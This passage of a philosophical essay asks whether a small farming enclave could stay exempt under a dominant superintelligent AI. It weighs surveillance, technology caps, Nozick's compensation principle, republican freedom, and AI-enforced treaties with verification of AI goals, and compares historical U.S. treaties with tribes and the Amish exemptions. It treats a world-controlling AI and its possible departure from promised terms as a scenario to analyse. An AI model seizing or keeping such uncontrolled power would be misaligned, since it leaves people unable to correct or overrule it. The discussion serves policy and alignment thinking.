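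The argument for putting a guard inside the colony is weaker on Earth, where a dominant AI could learn of trouble in the valley within a fraction of a second and reach it within minutes. It would need a guard inside only for harms it couldn't detect from outside or couldn't stop once they started. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guard for Earth, run by an artificial superintelligence (ASI), and predicts that watching for invasions would be easy and watching for bioterrorism a little trickier. If a country prepared to invade another, the guard would warn it that the invasion would fail. If the country went ahead, the guard would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

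### A thousand unwatched enclaves

Consider a hypothetical world with 1,000 unwatched enclaves. Each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent. Over 1,000 years there are a million enclave-years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row after the first changes only what it mentions.

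| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 enclaves, one in a million per year, 1,000 years | 63% |
| 100 years | 9.5% |
| One in 10 million per year | 9.5% |
| One in 100,000 per year | More than 99.99% |
| The yearly chance halves every century | 13% |
| A 25% chance that the weapon is possible at all, and then four in a million per year | 25% |
| The valley is the only unwatched enclave | 0.1% |

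The row with the 25% chance has the same average yearly risk as the first row, but the enclaves' risks are not independent, because either all of them could build the weapon or none could. Real dangers may often be like this. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If triggering it is physically impossible, no number of enclaves could do it.

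If the valley's people pointed to the last row and asked the AI to trust only them, the other 999 enclaves could ask for the same thing, and an AI that grants exemptions on principle would have to agree. For the total risk to stay below 1%, each enclave's yearly chance would have to be below about one in 100 million. It's hard to see how anyone could establish that for a place nobody may enter.

A trial period would not help much either. A reader of Forethought's article suggests increasing people's resources tenfold at a time and watching what goes wrong before going further. But if the AI left ten enclaves unwatched for a century, a risk of one in a million per enclave per year would materialize in only about one in a thousand such trials.

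The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. The original assumptions give a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe each year. If it killed a million people out of eight billion, each person's yearly risk of dying in one would be about one in eight million, less than a thousandth of the present risk of dying on the road. People accept the risk from cars to get around, so they might accept a much smaller one to let others live freely. Very few would accept the one-in-a-thousand yearly risk they would face if a catastrophe killed everyone. The security argument is therefore strong if an enclave could cause extinction and rather weak if it could at worst cause a local disaster.

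### Inspection, a cap or a perimeter

If the AI decides it must do something about the valley, it could inspect the valley, cap the technology allowed there, or guard the border without looking inside.

The most thorough kind of inspection is probably what Bostrom calls a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. At $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output, and monitoring the valley would cost $1.4 million a year. Bostrom acknowledges that people who think everything is being recorded may become bland and guarded. The tag would also come close to defeating the whole purpose of the enclave for people who refused the AI because they didn't want it in their lives.

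Inspection could be much lighter. Forethought hopes that guards would need to watch only large industrial facilities. In the valley, this might mean the clinic's laboratory and the brewery, whose tanks could also grow bacteria. Bostrom describes a further safeguard called structured transparency, in which the system operates only if several independent parties agree, and each sees only what it needs. Under a dominant AI, however, a truly independent party would be hard to find. Light inspection also misses whatever people do in kitchens, which is where they would work if mass destruction ever became as easy as in Bostrom's example of the battery and the glass.

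A cap on technology would suit the valley's present residents well. The AI might forbid computers above a certain size and machines that make DNA, which the farmers don't own and mostly don't want. Bostrom suggests something similar for today's world, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine. But a cap would stop the valley from making its own modern vaccines, so it would always depend on outsiders for them. A farmer's granddaughter who wanted to be a geneticist would have to leave. The AI would also need to check that people were obeying the cap. It could search imports at the border, but that wouldn't reveal what people built from local materials. Nor could a cap stop someone from making a weapon out of things that every household needs.

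With a guarded perimeter, the AI checks everything that leaves the valley but doesn't interfere with life inside it. It would scan the wool, filter the river where it leaves the valley, and perhaps quarantine the wool buyer for two weeks. This arrangement limits self-rule the least but restricts contact with everyone else the most. Bats and mosquitoes crossing the perimeter would be a constant problem. The perimeter also wouldn't protect the residents, who could all die of a virus that never got out, and it couldn't contain vacuum decay or a missile too fast for the guard to stop.

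| Arrangement | Cost in self-rule | Dangers it can miss | Cruelty it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Privacy, and perhaps frankness | Whatever happens where nobody looks | Anything the inspectors may not report |
| Cap on technology | Choices of later generations, and independence in medicine | Weapons made from ordinary materials | Cruelty to children and animals, and to digital minds on small or hidden computers |
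| Guarded perimeter | Free movement and trade | Harms too fast to stop at the border | Nearly all of it |

For a farming valley, a mild cap with checks on imports seems the least intrusive arrangement that would do much good if highly destructive weapons are hard to make. But if one person could kill billions with something made at home, only home inspections would be enough, and the valley would lose most of what it wanted.

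### Cruelty that threatens nobody outside

An AI that watched an enclave only for weapons would have no reason to stop a man from beating his son, because the beating endangers no one outside the enclave. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a guard that would prevent genocide but leave individual murders to the ordinary police. In a community of 10,000, the police may be related to the murderer and unwilling to arrest him.

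A gate in the perimeter would help a fifteen-year-old who could walk to it, but not a baby or a pig. UniGov dealt with this by regulating child-rearing in every community, which required sending people inside. An AI that guarded only the border could still learn something about cruelty inside from people who left, as police now learn about closed sects from former members, but usually years after the cruelty began.

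Digital minds would make the problem much bigger. If each needed only the 20 watts a brain uses, one megawatt could support 50,000 of them, five times the valley's population, and the valley's river could supply several megawatts. The valley's farmers have no interest in creating digital minds to abuse, but the founder of another enclave might, and the computers would fit in a shed. Measuring the shed's electricity use would not be enough to find the victims. Forethought points out that from a distance, computers running one kind of mind would probably look the same as computers running another. A cap on computing power would prevent such abuse on a large scale without anyone reading what the computers did, which is a strong reason for a cap even where weapons are no concern.

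Forethought's code forbids "astronomical suffering", which would probably not cover 50,000 minds, let alone one child. A lower threshold would protect more victims, but the AI would have to know much more about every household to apply it. Once the AI has seen the man beat his son, leaving the family alone is a decision to let the beating continue, so the omission argument fully applies. Designers could build sensors that recognized only weapons and discarded everything else. The AI would then not be knowingly allowing the beating, but the boy would still have nobody to help him.

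### Nozick's independents

If the valley can't be left wholly unwatched, its people might reasonably ask what the AI owes them in return. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers a similar question about people without a state who hire companies to protect their rights. One company becomes dominant in its territory, but a few people, whom he calls independents, never sign up. If an independent thinks one of the company's clients stole his horse, he may try to punish the client himself, using a method the company thinks could easily convict the innocent.

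Nozick concludes that the company may forbid the independent to use that method on its clients, but only if it compensates him for the disadvantage. He compares this to forbidding an epileptic to drive, even though the epileptic might drive his whole life without hurting anyone. Other people may protect themselves this way, but they must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary part of life. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. Nozick rejects the objection that people either have a right to forbid something or they don't, replying that they may have a right to forbid it only if they compensate the person affected.

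According to *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026), the company compensates the independents by protecting them against its own clients, sometimes for less than the usual fee. It stays out of quarrels among the independents. An AI that followed the same rule would leave the valley's courts alone. But if an outsider stole sheep and the valley's people formed an armed party to get them back, the AI could stop the party, provided it offered to help recover the sheep.

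The same principle would let the AI ban a virus laboratory without compensation, since building one isn't a normal activity. If it closed the clinic's small vaccine laboratory, however, it might have to supply the vaccines free. But Nozick requires compensation only for a disadvantage relative to the normal situation, and a dominant AI largely determines what is normal. If it closed every private laboratory in the world, the valley would be no worse off than anyone else, and the AI could argue that it owed nothing.

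### Who sets the price, and who can refuse it

In Nozick's account, the company decides which methods are too risky. As Warren quotes him, it can do so because its members "are applying the principle and have the muscle". It may also forbid any method "about which insufficient information is available". This is a serious problem for an enclave that wants privacy, because the AI would have too little information about a place it doesn't watch. The AI could use the enclave's refusal of inspection as a reason to forbid almost anything the enclave did that might affect outsiders. The economist Murray Rothbard complained that "the sky is the limit" once fear of other people's risky activities justifies force.

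The valley couldn't bargain over the payment either. Nozick thinks that someone who gives up a dangerous activity should receive only enough to make up for the loss, and no share of the benefit other people get from being safer. He has a good reason, since otherwise people could threaten to do something dangerous just to be paid for stopping. But the rule also applies to people who threaten nobody. Suppose each of eight billion outsiders would pay one cent a year to be sure that the clinic made no vaccines. Together they would pay $80 million a year, or $8,000 for every resident of the valley. If free vaccines worth $200,000 made up for the loss, the valley would get the vaccines and the outsiders would keep the rest of the benefit.

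The example also shows that a dominant AI could easily offer far more than the minimum. It could let a panel chosen by the valley set the amount, which would answer much of the objection about who sets the price, though the AI would still have to honour the panel's decision.

Someone who doesn't want the payment is harder to answer. Warren notes that Nozick seems to let people refuse the company's services, but the prohibition remains, and Nozick apparently thinks the offer was enough to avoid violating their rights. The anarchist Roy Childs joked that the compensation for being subjected to the state is "nothing less than the State". Similarly, if the AI forbids the valley's people to protect themselves and then offers its own protection, it is offering what they already refused. Money or land would be a better offer. But if a resident thinks it wrong to live under any AI's inspection, perhaps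 no amount would be enough, since full compensation, by Nozick's own definition, has to leave her no worse off. The AI would then have to leave her uninspected or admit that it was overriding her for other people's safety. Admitting this seems more honest than calling the payment a trade. Overriding her might also be justified if she could otherwise kill millions, since few people think that anyone has a right to impose such a risk.

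### A guard that almost never acts

Defenders of a minimal guard could reply that all this treats a small restriction as conquest. International inspectors visit Japan's nuclear plants without governing the country. If the AI watched for a handful of weapons and otherwise did nothing, the valley's people could choose their own laws, schools and religion for a thousand years without ever encountering it. They would lose their exemption only from one or two rules that they never wanted to break. Bostrom's nearly undetectable singleton would be a guard of this kind.

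This reply is persuasive about rules. A person who may do anything except build a plague is much freer than most people alive today, and that one exception does not make her exemption worthless. The comparison with Japan is less reassuring about who makes the final decision, because Japan agreed to the inspections by treaty and could withdraw from it, while the valley could not.

The reply also assumes that the guard stays minimal. Bostrom worries that a surveillance system built for emergencies could amount to "turnkey totalitarianism" for anyone who gained control of it. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that an AI might be better than human police, because people might be able to build one that never used its surveillance for anything but guarding. If people could prove this about the guard, the valley would have much less to fear from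 it than from human police with the same sensors.

Even a perfectly obedient guard would enforce whatever prohibitions its code contained, and under Forethought's proposal a vote could add more. The valley would have one vote in 800,000 on whether the guard should start enforcing vaccination or the school curriculum. A code that nobody could change would protect the valley from such votes, but then the guard couldn't stop a weapon that nobody foresaw when writing the code.

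## Whether exemption comes down to an allotment decided by others

Somebody has to write the guard's code, and somebody also has to draw the valley's border, measure its share of sunlight and decide which machines its people may own. In most proposals the people who do this live outside the valley. A sceptic could therefore accept that a dominant AI would leave the valley in peace for a thousand years, and still object that its exemption is only an allotment, a portion that other people measured out:

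1. The exempt have no part in forming the AI's goal.
2. The AI's goal fixes their border, their share of resources and the technology they may have.
3. The wishes of the included form that goal.
4. So the included fix the border, the share and the permitted technology of the exempt.
5. Whatever a group holds on terms that other people fix is a grant from those people.
6. So everything the exempt hold is a grant from the included.

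The allocation argument also started from the AI's control of land and water, but it concluded that nobody can be exempt. Under this objection, the valley can be exempt from nearly every rule. The objection adds only that the valley's people are exempt because outsiders were willing to exempt them.

Step 1 is true of anyone who chooses Hibbard's level 2 and takes her values out of the sum, but not of people who stay in the extrapolation base. Staying in makes little difference for the valley, though, because its people have 1/800,000 of the say. Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80% might disenfranchise the other 20% under CEV, so a group as small as the valley's can hardly rely on its votes. Step 3 is false if the designers write the exemption in advance, because they then fix the terms. The valley's people would still live on terms that outsiders chose, though they might find it easier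 to argue with twenty programmers than against the idealized wishes of eight billion people.

Step 2 needs a qualification, because a goal can refer to what the exempt people did themselves. Suppose the AI's goal lets every community keep the land it farmed in the year before the AI took control. The valley's border then follows its own hedges and ditches. But outsiders preferred this rule to others, such as an equal division of land, which would have left the valley with about a fifth of its area.

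Step 5 uses the word "grant" loosely. If Nozick is right about who owns the fields, the included give the farmers nothing by leaving them alone, just as police officers who return a stolen bicycle don't give its owner a present. But the farmers still depend on the included deciding to leave them alone, as the owner depends on the police deciding to return the bicycle. The grant might include more sunlight than the valley could ever use, but outsiders would still have chosen the amount.

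### Living under a kind master

Republican political philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, think it matters who decided even if the valley gets what it wants. They hold that a person is free only when nobody has uncontrolled power over her, and they call living under such power "domination".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two standard examples. In one, a kindly master mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom means not being interfered with, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods. In the other, an empire neglects a colony whose people have no political rights. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. By the same definition, independence has made them less free. Most people find both conclusions hard to believe. In 1769 the writer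 Joseph Priestley described the lightly governed American colonies as living in servitude, because a people who could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

The valley would closely resemble the neglected colony. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains what is missing by comparing a choice to a set of doors. Isaiah Berlin thought a free choice needs every door open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door at will. Even if he never does, he has what Pettit calls standby control, because people can go through only as long as he lets them.

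| Theory | What makes a choice unfree | Farmers whose fields the AI could flood, but doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Something prevents the option the person prefers | Free to farm |
| Berlin | Somebody interferes with any of the options, wanted or not | Free to farm |
| Pettit | Somebody else controls any of the options, even without interfering | Not free, because they farm only while the AI allows it |

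Standby control can change how people behave. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, points out that a slave will tailor his actions to his master's interests if he expects the master to step in otherwise. Similarly, the valley's council might drop a plan to ban traders who consult the AI because one member wonders aloud whether the AI would mind. The council would then no longer be governing as it sees fit, even though the AI has threatened nobody and may not mind the ban.

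Critics including Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that non-domination is only an obscure name for being safe from interference. On their view, if the chance that the AI ever floods the valley is one in a billion, the farmers have almost all the freedom they could want. Pettit replies that people can become safer if their master improves or if they reduce his power over them, but that only reducing his power makes them free.

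The critics are right that safety matters too. Many farmers would rather live under an AI that could flood their fields but almost certainly never will than under a village council that floods them every ten years while staying within its constitution. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a community whose well-known and fairly applied rules regulate every detail of life. Nobody there is at another's mercy, but few people would want to live there. Uncontrolled power isn't always objectionable either, since parents have a great deal of it over small children. But parents lose that power when their children grow up, while the AI might keep its power over the valley forever.

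It is also unclear who would dominate the valley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, meaning beings that act intentionally on beliefs and desires. An AI that makes plans for the whole world would probably qualify. The included would have set the valley's terms, but they would not dominate anyone if they could no longer change the AI's goal. The valley's people could therefore complain both that outsiders fixed the terms and that the AI could still break them. An arrangement might resolve either complaint without resolving the other.

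### Every legal right rests on someone's power

A dairy farmer in Denmark keeps her fields only as long as parliament keeps the property laws in place, just as the monastery keeps its tax exemption only as long as the law allows it. If this makes her farm a grant, then all legal rights are grants, and the valley's people have no more reason to complain than anyone else with a legal right.

The reply also applies inside the AI's world. The AI's goal sets the terms on which a city dweller who accepts its rule holds her flat, and she had a one-in-eight-billion say in forming that goal. Someone in the valley who left the base had no say, so the two are almost equally powerless. The city dweller is luckier mainly because billions of others want roughly what she wants, so a goal they form will usually suit her too.

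The Danish farmer is in a much stronger position than either of them. She can vote, sue, complain to a newspaper or move to Sweden, and her government can't function unless a great many people cooperate. In 1741 Hume observed that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the people they govern are always stronger. A dominant AI would not need police officers to seize every farm in Denmark, but a government would need officers willing to do it, and many of them have parents who farm.

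*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent system that governs people. When a human institution dominates, people can rewrite its mandate or replace its officials. Legislators occasionally change the mandates of independent central banks, for example. If the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and everyone else, there is no institution to reform. People might keep a formal right to overrule the AI but be unable to use it.

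The fact that all rights rest on power shows that a grant can be well worth having, as a Danish farm is, but it doesn't make the valley's grant as secure as the farm.

### Whether an AI could bind itself more reliably than a state

The AI might make up for this weakness by keeping its promises better than any parliament. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that the United States is ahead in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything people can. If the United States could credibly promise to share the benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty, those countries would feel less need to race. China might even let the United States go first in return for such a guarantee. MacAskill thinks the United States should want this deal, because 80% of enormous benefits is much better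 than an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of none.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, explains how an AGI could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely. Applied to the valley, his method would go roughly like this:

1. Before any AI is dominant, the designers and the valley's people agree on a text that covers the border, the river's ten cubic metres a second and the few weapons the AI may look for.
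2. The designers train the AI to understand the text and to have its enforcement as a goal.
3. They build every police and military machine to obey the text, and to prevent anyone from building machines that don't.
4. They store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
5. As the AI learns and changes, they or their machines reload the original copy to check that later versions still keep to the agreement.

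MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. No state can do this. Legislators die or lose elections, and their successors may want the river. *Treaty-Following AI* makes a related proposal for today's states, in which their AI agents would follow orders unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. If the treaty forbade diverting the river, such an agent would refuse an official's order to do so.

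Whether this would end the AI's domination depends on what makes power arbitrary. Frank Lovett, another leading republican, holds that power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it, even when circumstances change, and everyone concerned knows what they are. A dominant AI that kept a published treaty for centuries could pass this test, even if nobody in the valley had helped to write it. Pettit's test is whether the people subject to the power control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob doesn't dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions. To pass Pettit's test, the AI would have to be controlled by the valley's people in a similar way, perhaps under a treaty that they helped to write and that only they could relax.

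A treaty-keeping AI still has the strength to flood the valley, but that doesn't necessarily make it just a kind master with a steady temper, as a sceptic could claim. If it is built so that no thought process could lead it to breach the treaty, it may be more like a bridge, and people don't usually say that a bridge stays up out of kindness. The comparison with a master would be fair if the AI kept the treaty only because it currently thought doing so was best, and might think otherwise next year.

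The valley's people would also need a way to tell which of these AIs they had. MacAskill says that an AI-enforced treaty requires each side to verify that the other's machines will obey the treaty, and he hopes that researchers will learn to read an AGI's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Two great powers could each send experts, but the valley has no experts or computers, so it would have to hire outsiders. It would have to do this before the AI became dominant, because afterwards the AI might have made the auditors' tools.

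If the binding did work, the valley would be exempt from final authority, and the objection that the AI could break the terms would be much weaker. In the same way, a child's birthday bicycle is hers once her aunt has given it to her, even though the aunt chose the colour. The allotment argument would still be right that others set the terms, but the valley's exemption would no longer be an allotment, because nobody could take it back.

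*How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, because nobody yet knows what the right arrangements are. It quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that a law kept in force for more than 19 years is "an act of force and not of right". Intelsat, an international satellite project, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped bring in other countries alongside the United States.

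If the valley's treaty expired after 19 years of a dominant AI, its people would have nothing to bargain with, whereas Intelsat's members could still bargain when their first agreements ran out. A safer clause would keep the old terms in force until both sides agreed to new ones. But that would again raise Yudkowsky's worry about guarantees that their holders refuse to give up, and outsiders born after the treaty could then make Jefferson's complaint.

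Finally, somebody must have a reason to make the promise. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares deals about sharing power to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes. While two powers don't know which of them will end up stronger, both can gain by agreeing to share. A reader replies that parties have often broken such deals once they became the stronger side. This reason to share doesn't extend to the valley, because everyone already knows it won't end up stronger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says that handing power back to others "would be the project's choice", but recommends that the first AGI project reassure outside countries about their sovereignty, partly because frightened countries might steal the AI or attack the project. Ten thousand farmers pose no such threat, so their best hope may be a general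 promise to all small communities, which the great powers might make for their own reasons or because they think it right.

### A say over the terms alone

Outsiders would have less control over the terms of the valley's exemption if the valley's people had a say in those terms only. The AI would count the valley people's wishes about their border, their river, inspections, permitted machines and the age at which a child may leave, but they would leave what it does with Jupiter to everyone else.

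Counting each person equally would not help the valley, because it would again have 1/800,000 of the say. The valley and the rest of the world would have to count as two parties, with neither able to impose terms on the other. The terms they reach would then depend heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose a city would pay up to $50 million a year for half the river's water, and losing that water would cost the valley $20 million in harvests.

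| If they don't agree | Likely result | Valley's yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The river stays as it is | The city pays $35 million for the water, and each side gains equally | $15 million gain |
| The city may take the water | The city takes it, since the valley can't afford to outbid it | $20 million loss |

The valley has a say in both cases, but the default is worth $35 million a year to it, or $3,500 per resident. Whoever sets the default therefore decides much of the outcome before the talks begin.

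The city and the valley will also disagree about what counts as a term of the exemption. The valley's people will say the river is one, while the city will say the river is a matter of its own water supply, on which the valley has no vote. If the included settle this dispute, they can remove any term they want. If the valley's people settle it, they can add the city's power stations, the number of solar collectors in space and perhaps the wool buyer's conversation. A joint panel would avoid both results, but somebody has to choose its members and decide what happens when they tie. The city and the valley will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the river, and a second panel to choose the first one's members would raise the same problem.

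The regress stops only when both sides happen to agree or when some rule takes effect without the valley's approval. In the second case, the allotment argument applies again one level up, because outsiders have given the valley its say and set its limits. Democracies face the same problem. People can't vote on who should have a vote until somebody has decided who may take part, so every democracy began with a rule that its voters hadn't approved. Citizens can live with this if they can change the rule later, and the valley could too if its people had a lasting share in revising the list.

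Designers could also narrow the dispute by counting as a term anything that changed the valley's river, air or climate beyond natural variation. Neither side would control the measured result, but outsiders would still have chosen the test.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes a modified rule that gives each person some say over preferences about herself. This is the existing proposal closest to a limited say, but it faces a similar regress because somebody must decide which preferences are about her.

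Cederborg's rule covers everyone, but a veto for the exempt alone would be special treatment. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* suggests asking of any design which kind of person gains disproportionate influence, and here it would be anyone willing to claim an exemption. A contented city of a million people has 1/8,000 of the say over the world, but if it declared itself exempt, it could block any change to its terms. Cities would therefore have a strong reason to claim falsely that they had always objected to the AI. The designers could discourage this by making the exempt give up something valuable, such as most of the AI's services, which the valley's people don't want anyway.

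How the AI consulted the valley would also matter. It might predict exactly what the residents would say about a dam and act on the prediction without asking them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that prediction can't replace participation, because people need to be able to bring in what only they know, contest a decision and demand reasons for it. On this view, a decision made without participation lacks legitimacy even if it is correct. A meeting would plainly be better for people who object to the AI modelling their minds. But an AI that can out-argue champion debaters could probably steer the meeting, so the valley might want it to send human negotiators and let them settle the matter without its advice.

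A resident who thinks the AI has no authority over her might refuse to negotiate the terms, since bargaining could look like accepting its right to set them. Giving her a say in the terms would not answer her objection, although an AI could still leave her alone.

### Treaties that a stronger government broke

Communities have lived inside far stronger states on promised terms, and the United States has made many such promises. In the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, it promised the Kiowa and Comanche tribes that no later surrender of their shared reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. This gave the tribes a veto over changes to their own border, which the valley would want too.

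In 1892 federal commissioners obtained an agreement to break up the reservation, and Congress ratified an amended version in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, arguing that the commissioners had used fraud and had too few signatures. He lost in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). The U.S. Supreme Court held that "the power exists to abrogate the provisions of an Indian treaty", presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to look into the fraud claim. The treaty required the tribe's consent, but the stronger party decided whether that requirement was binding.

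Lone Wolf's case was part of a policy called allotment. Under an 1887 law, the government divided many shared reservations into individual plots, commonly 160 acres for the head of a family, and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Many families later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribal land fell by 65%, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)* reports that the Kiowas' holdings fell by over 90% in the same period. In 1955 a federal commission awarded the Kiowas, Comanches and Plains Apaches $2 million for land taken illegally.

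Greed for land drove much of this, but some of the policy's strongest supporters called themselves friends of the Indian. They sincerely believed that private farms would help people whose shared way of life they thought had no future. That belief should worry the valley's residents more than the greed does, because a dominant AI might have no use for their fields, but eight billion well-meaning outsiders might still be sure that their children deserved something better.

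Later courts have treated the tribes somewhat better. EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that nobody has overturned the 1903 decision, but more recent rulings have set constitutional limits on what Congress may do, especially to tribal property. In 1980, for instance, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills. The government can't make them accept it, and the unclaimed fund has since grown to over $1 billion, but the Sioux still don't have the hills.

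### Promises about water and borders

The dispute closest to the valley's own began on the Milk River in Montana, where settlers upstream of the Fort Belknap reservation took so much water that the reservation's fields ran short. The 1888 agreement that created the reservation didn't mention water rights. In Winters v. United States (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that the settlers had to let enough water through for the tribes. It held that the agreement had implicitly reserved that water, because the land would have been nearly worthless without it.

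Arizona v. Navajo Nation (2023) limited what such a right guarantees. The Navajo reservation is very dry, and roughly a third of its homes have no running water. The Navajo Nation wanted the federal government to assess its water needs and make a plan to meet them. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the treaty of 1868 had reserved water for the reservation but didn't oblige the government to take active steps to secure it. A similar promise would stop an AI from damming the valley's river, but it wouldn't require the AI to act if the river dried up by itself, or if nobody could prove that the AI was the cause.

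In the 1830s the United States promised the Creek Nation a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma. For over a century Oklahoma treated the reservation as if it no longer existed. In McGirt v. Oklahoma (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never clearly ended it. About three million acres, including most of Tulsa, were therefore still a reservation for the purposes of federal criminal law, and Oklahoma could not try tribal members for serious crimes there. But the Court also said that Congress could end the reservation whenever it chose, provided it said so plainly. In 2022, again five to four, the Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on such land.

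The Creek promise had survived partly through inertia. Congress had weakened the tribe's government and divided its land, but it never passed a law ending the reservation, and the Court refused to read one into what Congress had done. Designers could copy this rule by making the AI treat the valley's exemption as unchanged unless a demanding public procedure had explicitly altered it, so that gradual encroachment would never amount to a repeal.

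### The Amish exemptions

The Amish, a Christian group who live mostly by farming and limit their use of modern technology, have fared much better. They object to insurance because they think church members should look after one another. When Social Security, the national pension scheme, began to cover farmers in 1955, some Amish refused to pay the tax. In 1961 federal agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, during his spring ploughing. The story made the government look ridiculous. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups that oppose such insurance, have existed since at least 1950 and provide for their own dependants. Members who take the exemption give up the benefits.

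In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend the Amish exemption from Social Security taxes to an Amish employer's taxes on his Amish workers, but Congress did so in 1988. The exemption has grown since 1965, although Congress could repeal it at any time.

The Amish also won an exemption from compulsory schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16 and fined three fathers five dollars each for keeping children of 14 and 15 at home after the eighth grade. In Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972), the Supreme Court held that the law violated the families' freedom of religion. It stressed that the Amish had lived this way for centuries and taught their children useful work, and that few other groups could show as much. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had testified about what she wanted. He wrote that the others might have wanted to be pianists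 or astronauts, and that nobody had asked them. The valley's fifteen-year-old would be in the same position.

Several things seem to have made the Amish grants last. They cost outsiders very little, since there are about 400,000 Amish today, roughly one American in 850, and those who don't pay into Social Security don't draw pensions from it. Nobody else wanted what the exemptions protected, whereas thousands of settlers wanted the Kiowas' land. The cut-off date of 1950 stopped people from founding a new sect to avoid the tax. And because the Amish generally avoid lawsuits, it helped that sympathetic outsiders organized their defence in Yoder. On this evidence, the valley's school and clinic would be safer than its river, because the river is the only one a city might want.

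### How far an AI resembles Congress

These cases come from one country, and a dominant AI would differ from its government in ways that could make an exemption more or less secure. Settlers needed land to live on and could vote for politicians who promised it to them. An AI with the Sun's energy would be under much less pressure to take a valley. It could also carry out a promise for centuries without facing an election. By the time Congress divided the Kiowa reservation, almost none of its members from the time of the treaty were left.

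On the other hand, the tribes had some strength when they signed. The United States made peace at Medicine Lodge partly because war on the plains was expensive, and it stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, as their power to resist was fading. The valley would never have had such power. The successes also depended on divisions within the government and the public. The Creek Nation benefited when a court disagreed with a state, and the Amish when Congress went further than a court. A single AI would have no separate court or legislature to overrule it unless its designers had built one that it couldn't control, so the valley's people might have nowhere to appeal if it misread their treaty.
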